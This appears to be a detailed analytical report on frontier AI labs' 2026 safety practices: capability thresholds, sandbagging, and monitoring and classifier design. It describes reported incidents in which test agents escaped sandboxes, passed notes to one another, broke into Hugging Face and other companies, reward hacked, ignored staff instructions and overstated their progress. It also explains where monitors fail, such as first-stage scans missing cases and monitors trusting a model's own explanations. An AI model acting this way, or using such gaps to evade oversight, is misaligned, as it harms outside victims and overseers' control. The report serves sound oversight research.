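The level a company assigns to a model's AI research ability depends heavily on how the company measures progress. A model that doubled the pace of AI progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. A model could reach OpenAI's High level by being a very good assistant, even if it didn't speed up progress overall. Google DeepMind gives no figure for its acceleration level. Because that level applies only after someone has used the model to speed up AI development, the company could not tell from tests alone whether a model had reached it.

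Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, which together give a ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81, so the company would need roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year to cross the threshold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling research effort does not always double the results.

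Anthropic added a further condition in July 2026. The company would not consider this part of the threshold crossed if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace was steady or slowing. It reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might continue without accelerating. But Anthropic could then come to depend on AI for much of its progress without crossing the threshold, as long as the models could not yet replace its whole research staff.

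### How Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1

Anthropic used both test scores and judgement to decide which safeguards Mythos 5.1 needed, according to the model's September 2026 system card. For known biological weapons, the company had set a score for some tests above which it would consider the result notable. That score was 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The model also scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images, on which human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed its first biology threshold, and applied the protections it uses for models that have crossed it.

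The company decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, a decision that relied much more on experts' opinions. Specialists tried to develop attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers reported that the model rarely had original ideas, went along with weak plans, and made errors that only an expert would catch.

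One exercise gave some support to the opposite conclusion. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

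Anthropic agreed that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this exercise. But its threshold is whether a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world throughout the development of a weapon, which the exercise did not test. The company's conclusion is therefore reasonable, though the evidence does not prove it. Anthropic expressed some uncertainty and gave Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than its less capable models have.

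### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can no longer measure the limits of a model's abilities once the model gets nearly everything right. Anthropic did not run its automated AI-research tests on Mythos 5.1 because its recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them.

Anthropic now uses a harder test called CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 fell short of that. But Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below an older model, Claude Opus 5, even though staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible reason is that it ran shorter investigations. Scores on CoBench can still rise, but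 the test may not rank models correctly.

A high score can also mislead if the test's answers were in the model's training data. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. Because of this concern, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

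Other tests are poor substitutes for the real task. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. The test's automatic grading could pass designs that would not work in reality and reject some that would work.

### Weak elicitation and Anthropic's lapses in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported four ways in which it had fallen short. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its policy page:

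- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to show that the model was a sixfold scale-up away from danger, as the policy required.

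Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay, which the company says it used to improve its elicitation. The missing techniques matter more. A model that can reason step by step may solve problems it would otherwise fail, so testers who leave this out could mistake poor testing for a lack of ability. Anthropic also said that its methods could not predict with confidence the sixfold margin it had promised.

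Anthropic deserves credit for publishing lapses that outsiders could hardly have discovered, but it responded to them mostly by loosening the rules. It extended the interval between tests to six months, replaced the sixfold margin with more general requirements, and dropped a figure for how much computing power to spend on elicitation. It argued that rushing makes tests worse and that specific methods soon go out of date, which may well be true. But similar shortcomings would now be harder to identify because the rules contain fewer numerical targets.

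Testers still struggle to elicit a model's full abilities. The specialists who assessed Mythos 5.1 generally used an early helpful-only version, which sometimes refused dangerous biology tasks or did them poorly. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold for new weapons because of certain weaknesses, but it suspects that these were somewhat worse in the early version than in the finished model. It saw similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence.

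Google DeepMind thinks elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities, is less of a concern for AI research than for weapons. Attackers might work harder than a company's testers to get a model's help with a weapon, but Google DeepMind doubts that anyone will work much harder than Google to speed up AI development. It therefore looks at its own progress as well as at test results.

### When companies rely on judgement

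As tests become less useful, companies have to rely more on opinion. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's AI-research threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, although its policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold.

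Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and revised the definition of this threshold again in April and July. In its notes on the July version, the company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it has struggled to make the threshold measurable.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most important evidence was its own staff's experience of working with the model. They reported that it stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished and ignored important instructions. The company judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Months of real work may well reveal more than a benchmark does, but outsiders cannot repeat this work. The people making the judgement also work for the company that would bear the burden of stronger safeguards if the model crossed the threshold.

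Anthropic's evidence on the pace of progress is hard to check too. On its combined index of test results, Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0 (uncertainty range about 158 to 169) and the earlier Mythos 5 scores 159.5 (about 156 to 165), so the ranges overlap widely. The company has removed many of its other measures of acceleration from the public version of its risk report, and says they lag behind events.

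METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, assessed Mythos 5.1 using ten working days of access and information from Anthropic. It found the model particularly impressive at a task that involved training a small language model quickly, but below expert level on two tests that needed more judgement. METR tentatively suspected that these abilities were not enough to fully automate AI research or drastically speed it up.

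The question is still in dispute. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) noted that Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, was Anthropic's first new model since an outside report on how far AI was accelerating the company's research. Two days after the release, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discussed the company's treatment of automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

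### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model performs in tests as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than usual or deliberately do badly (sandbagging). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. One way to look for sandbagging is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in that reasoning, and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which also makes the monitoring result less reassuring.

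OpenAI says that if it finds sandbagging, it will either use elicitation methods that overcome it or assume a "conservative upper bound" on the model's true performance. The first option requires testers to know when they have overcome the sandbagging, while the second amounts to applying safeguards because nobody can rule out the ability.

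## Safeguards during training and internal use

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can cause harm. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, although none of the companies intended them to. If a company applies safeguards only when it releases a model, the months before release are not covered.

### Why the risk starts before release

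In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks involve running code, installing software or searching the web, so developers give the model tools to do so. They usually confine the model to a sandbox, but a flaw in the sandbox or a connection left open by mistake can let it reach the internet.

Training can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup to copy the original and received a high score, which taught the model to repeat the behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking.

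Newer models also work at a task for longer. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while one of its long-running models often kept looking for ways around them. According to IT Brief New Zealand, staff told this model during a limited internal rollout to report some results only in the company's Slack, but it followed a benchmark's public instructions instead. OpenAI withdrew access and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before letting staff use the model again.

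Cybersecurity tests combine these risks. To find out what a model can do, testers tell it to attack a target, give it a lot of time, and turn off the filters that would block such requests from customers.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some of those 198 may have been impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and they began looking for the answers elsewhere.

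The agents' sandbox had no direct internet access, but it let them install software through an internal service. Agents that were supposed to work separately used that service to leave notes for one another and then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. Between 10 and 13 July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials they had found on the internet and further flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

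The agents gained nothing by it. Most had already worked out the right flag from public code, but they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they saw no need to stop it. The agents overloaded the software service on 4 July, and staff then found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating, and by 8 July agents were online again.

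Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began stopping the tests after an alert about agents attacking the company's network. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day, and made OpenAI's role public on 21 July.

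OpenAI had systems that could have caught this, but it did not run them on these tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using lessons from the incident.

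### The cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

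- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
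- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic contacted Irregular and the first three organisations on 27 July. When it published its findings three days later, it had not reached one of the three organisations, and the other two had not noticed the intrusions. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, members of Congress pointed out that the earliest of those three incidents had gone undetected for about three months. They also objected that Anthropic had not given them information they requested.

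Anthropic staff found the fourth case in transcripts that the company's first search had missed, while gathering material for an investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further case as serious as the four.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was part of the simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and it mostly behaved as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.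 Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Its first account came quickly, which helped the victims, but was too favourable to the model.

Meta's case is much less well documented. The company confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. News reports identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular said this was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed and involved no "sandbox escape", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

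*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a "full retrospective". In a letter of 7 August, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked when Meta had detected the activity, when it had told the affected organisation, and whether it had informed any federal agency (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She set a deadline of 7 September.

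| Case | When it happened | How the company found it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 10–13 July 2026 | Alert about OpenAI's own network, 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | From April 2026 | Review of past tests, begun 23 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | Gathering transcripts for METR, August | By September | September |
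| Meta | No date given in August | No details given in August | No date given in August | 5 August |

The risk remains when another organisation runs the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it access. According to OpenAI, UK AISI also found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol.

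In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases on a single day, in which models had hidden mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to public sites (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). An OpenAI agent had got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities did not hear of it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* late that month that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents. Many may prove trivial, but the number suggests that the companies did not have a full record of what their models had been doing.

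### OpenAI's new isolation and monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the safeguards the company introduced after the Hugging Face incident, during a partial pause in training.

To limit what a model can reach, OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It has also put more barriers between risky work and the internet, designed to stop a model that breaks one service from using that service alone to get online or into another internal network. These barriers address the weakness that the agents exploited in July, when they used a shared software service to get around the sandbox. The strictest rules apply to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, the model that OpenAI thought might have reached its Critical cyber threshold.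 In August, much of the work on Astra was still waiting for an environment that met these rules.

Monitoring is supposed to catch what isolation misses. Reading everything a model does with another powerful model would be very expensive, so OpenAI works in stages:

1. Small detectors, called activation classifiers, inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word that it produces at each step.
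2. If a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power the further a case goes. They examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as data theft or attempts to disable safeguards.
3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.

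Anthropic's search for past incidents shows why companies screen transcripts in stages. A first scan that took little compute removed about 98% of the transcripts, leaving 2% for a more compute-intensive review. However, anything the first scan misses never reaches the later stages.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the teams then have 30 minutes from being paged to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the system first detected a problem, even if everyone met both limits. The pause rule is still strong because it makes stopping the default. In June, staff had looked into an alert and let the test continue.

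OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks. This is a substantial amount, and a company in a close race would be tempted to reduce it by monitoring less.

In August, the requirement covered reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. For Astra, it also covered all other tool use. In October 2026, METR reported that testers from METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI then widened its coverage.

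On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot to help it answer a question, TechSpot reports. The new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection was much faster than in July, when agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days, but the response had not improved as much. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

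### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic has built for its riskiest tests, which looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so nobody has to reach a decision within half an hour. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in higher-risk training. For most other internal work by AI agents, it relies on offline monitoring, which reviews a model's actions afterwards and so can limit damage but not prevent it.

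The company tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents. Those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But some offline monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's mistaken insistence that it was in a simulation. A monitor that relies heavily on a model's explanation of its own actions can repeat the model's mistakes.

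Anthropic also asks outside organisations that run cyber tests on unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test and to confirm that the task has a solution. It asks them to write prompts that give instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access"). Each of these practices corresponds to something that went wrong in the summer.

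In September 2025, Google DeepMind promised to review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. This requires the company to assess the risk before its staff rely on a model, which neither OpenAI's pause rule nor Anthropic's classifier does. But a model could do damage during training without reaching those thresholds.

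All three companies have since signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord says companies should monitor models during training as well as deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. An outsider could establish a breach of the second promise if a victim came forward, but would usually need access to the company's records to establish a breach of the first.

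### Protecting model weights

This monitoring doesn't work on a stolen copy of a model, so companies have to secure the weights before the model is finished. They now have to guard against their own models as well as outside thieves. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and removed the copies it found elsewhere. It also promised stronger protection for Astra's weights, including encryption. Anthropic has cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, which helps because a thief would have to transfer a very large file out.

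A list of security measures does not show which attackers they would stop. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published a five-level scale that ranks security by the attackers it could withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the most determined operations of the most capable states at level 5. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used this scale to recommend level 2 for models at its weapons and cyber thresholds, which should stop professional attackers looking for an easy target. For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommended level 4, which should stop most operations by leading state hackers.

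Anthropic's 2025 security standard for models that might help people make known weapons required protection against criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company and a handful of other groups with similar resources. Anthropic reasoned that such a model would add little to the harm these attackers could already do. That is plausible if a state already has a weapons programme, but less convincing if the model can find software flaws faster than people can, because even a well-equipped intelligence service would want that ability.

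Outsiders can check very little of this. A company that described its defences in detail would help attackers, and California's SB 53 allows developers to redact what they publish to protect their cybersecurity. Meta describes its weight security practices in its evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1, but a reader cannot test whether they work. The absence of a reported theft does not prove much either, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the company may never notice. The most useful public evidence would be findings from an independent team that had tried to steal the weights, published in a form that omits the details but states what type of attacker the team imitated.

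## Safeguards against misuse and how they are tested

Securing the weights keeps a model on its developer's servers, but once the model is on sale, anyone with an account can send it requests. The developer has to block the few dangerous requests without refusing the many more harmless ones. Whether OpenAI keeps its promise to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at its High level depends partly on how well it does this.

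Companies use several layers of safeguards because every layer misses something. In October 2024, Anthropic set out a plan with four layers: access limits, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new weaknesses. It called the plan non-binding but has since built much the same system. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests adds a fifth layer.

### Limits on access

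A company can restrict its models' most dangerous abilities to customers it has vetted. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of partners. OpenAI decides access account by account. Organisations and individuals can apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives them fewer refusals on defensive security work. A separate programme covers biology.

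OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with an ordinary account, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required code demonstrating that a software flaw could be exploited. With the programme's "Daybreak Blue" access, it completed 92%. Security staff use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so honest defenders without approval lose a useful tool. Approved users still face limits. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more open-ended cyber requests.

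Vetting cannot stop someone who steals an approved account. OpenAI plans for this threat, and it still monitors vetted users and blocks them from getting the most dangerous kinds of help.

### Trained refusals

Developers also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This adds little delay or computation after training, but it also makes the model refuse some harmless requests. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two rows come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. SecureBio tested versions with further safeguards and counted blocked replies as well as refusals.

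| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safe handling of severe biology requests (maximum 1) | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Harmless biology requests not refused (maximum 1) | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Known attacks resisted, severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Known attacks resisted, cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| SecureBio: requests refused that should be | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

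Astra resists known attacks much better than Sol, but Sol's low scores don't reflect ordinary use, because OpenAI's automated attackers wrote these prompts to defeat the company's earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so familiarity alone can't explain Astra's high scores.

SecureBio's results are less favorable than OpenAI's own. About one in six requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse still got a substantive answer, although SecureBio has noted that such answers vary in risk. Astra also refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as Sol in SecureBio's test, and twice as many in OpenAI's.

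If OpenAI considers an account high-risk, it can switch that account to a stricter setting in which the model refuses most security work that could be used for either defense or attack.

### Why one classifier is not enough

A classifier checks the conversation separately from the model, so it can catch a dangerous reply that the model produces. Catching dangerous messages is difficult because they are very rare.

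Suppose, using invented numbers, that people send a model a billion messages a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would catch 95 and raise about a million false alarms, so only about one flag in 10,500 would be correct. Blocking every flagged message would mean refusing about a million harmless requests a day, and having staff read that many conversations would be impractical.

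A second classifier could check only the flagged messages. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 90 harmful messages and 10,000 harmless ones would remain flagged, so about one flag in 110 would be correct. This classifier could be much slower and more thorough, because it would read only about one message in a thousand.

But a message now has to trigger both classifiers before the company blocks it, so about ten harmful messages get through instead of five. Other layers can make up for this if any one of them can stop a request on its own. If the model refused 90 of the 100 harmful requests and the classifiers caught their usual 90% of the rest, only about one a day would succeed. In practice more would probably succeed, because attackers look for techniques that defeat the model and the classifiers together.

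### Anthropic's classifier studies

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a system that screens requests with one classifier and replies with another. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking an early prototype, which refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. The researchers then built a more practical version, which used 23% more computing power than running the model alone and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

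In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation the system needs. Their classifier evaluates each reply together with the request, because a reply can look harmless on its own. They also added a probe as a first stage, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, similar to OpenAI's activation classifiers. They estimate that, for two of Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 20,000 times fewer operations per token than a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

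The researchers also found that errors are less correlated between a probe and a classifier than between two classifiers, so using both makes it more likely that one will catch what the other misses.

Anthropic tested each version with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets round a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a field. They tried their techniques on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight.

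| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version: probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

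Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a technique that worked on all eight questions.

The reduction in computation is large and clear. The evidence that the final version is harder to defeat is weaker. If it were no better than the two-classifier version, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. Even the older design would have been expected to produce only about four. The final version's refusal rate is far below the 0.38% reported in 2025, but slightly above the rates of the two versions before it.

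A bounty also shows only what its participants could do. No participant found a technique that worked on every question against the two-classifier version, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Classifiers can still reduce the harm when an attacker gets past them. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions when an attacker used two techniques of the kind that had defeated the older design. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one technique and to 32% with the other. An attacker may therefore get a much less capable assistant, although the researchers warn that future techniques could preserve more of the model's ability.

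OpenAI's misuse monitor for Astra has a similar design. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model reasons about whether to block the reply. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also pauses a reply partway through to run a separate check for harm, so some innocent users have to wait.

### What a wide safety margin costs users

A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. A system that refuses 0.05% of all requests would hardly affect most people, but it could still block much of what a virologist asks.

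When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. It also set a wide "safety margin" for cybersecurity, so the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. An older, less capable model answers the blocked requests instead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered this switch "sometimes comically" broad.

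Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update reduced these switches by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger these switches, so the company acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, since most users don't need advanced biology. If the new classifier is as good at catching dangerous requests, the 85% reduction suggests how many of the original blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on research with both beneficial and harmful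 uses, but it doesn't say how often.

### Slower review

Reviewing conversations after they end allows companies to use more computing power without keeping users waiting. It can also find patterns that no single message reveals, such as a harmful project split into innocent-looking steps across several sessions or accounts. OpenAI sends accounts that exceed certain risk levels for deeper automated review, and sometimes human review, and may then restrict or ban them.

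Because this review happens afterwards, the user may already have the answer. The review is most useful against people who need many attempts or many answers. In the illustrative example, the two classifiers together miss about one harmful message in ten. An attacker who needed only one answer and tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting it, but would trigger about nine flags for reviewers. An attacker who needed ten separate answers, each on the first attempt, would have about a one in ten billion chance of getting them all.

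These calculations assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption, because a technique that works once will probably work on the next nine questions too. Companies and testers therefore worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about a single bad answer. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its biology safeguards. It expects that someone making a weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so it is less concerned about one reply getting past one layer.

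Review also reduces privacy, since a company cannot study conversations it has deleted. To use Fable 5, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the stated purpose is to catch new attacks and abuse spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms.

### Rapid response

When someone gets around a model's safeguards, the company has to repair them quickly. Fable 5's safeguards needed repair within days of its launch on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed them and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone.

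Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would handle variations. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic considered the original bypass minor. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Shortly after launch, the company had also said that another claimed jailbreak was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

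These disputes arise partly because the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which rates jailbreaks in cybersecurity from 0 to 4. The rating depends on four things:

- how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easily they can turn it into a working attack;
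- how easily they can find out about it.

A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other three criteria. For example, getting a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a company's claim about jailbreaks may apply to only one severity level. Anthropic has said that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the next version, but that covers only the top level of the scale. The company that built the safeguards may also rate their failures, though it can only raise a rating above the calculated score, not lower it.

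Anthropic now pays for round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and invites researchers to submit them through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes. It promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

### Measuring strength by effort

Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects any model of the current kind to have some universal jailbreaks. A company that calls its safeguards "robust" can therefore only mean that defeating them takes a lot of time, skill or money. An outsider can measure how much by having experts try to defeat them.

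UK AISI has tested safeguards for several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and over seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. They expect a novice would take far longer.

The comparison shows that a determined company can make attacks much harder, but part of the difference is that the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack required a new technique. Once someone publishes a technique, others can use it without repeating the work, so the seven-hour figure holds only until the technique spreads or the company blocks it.

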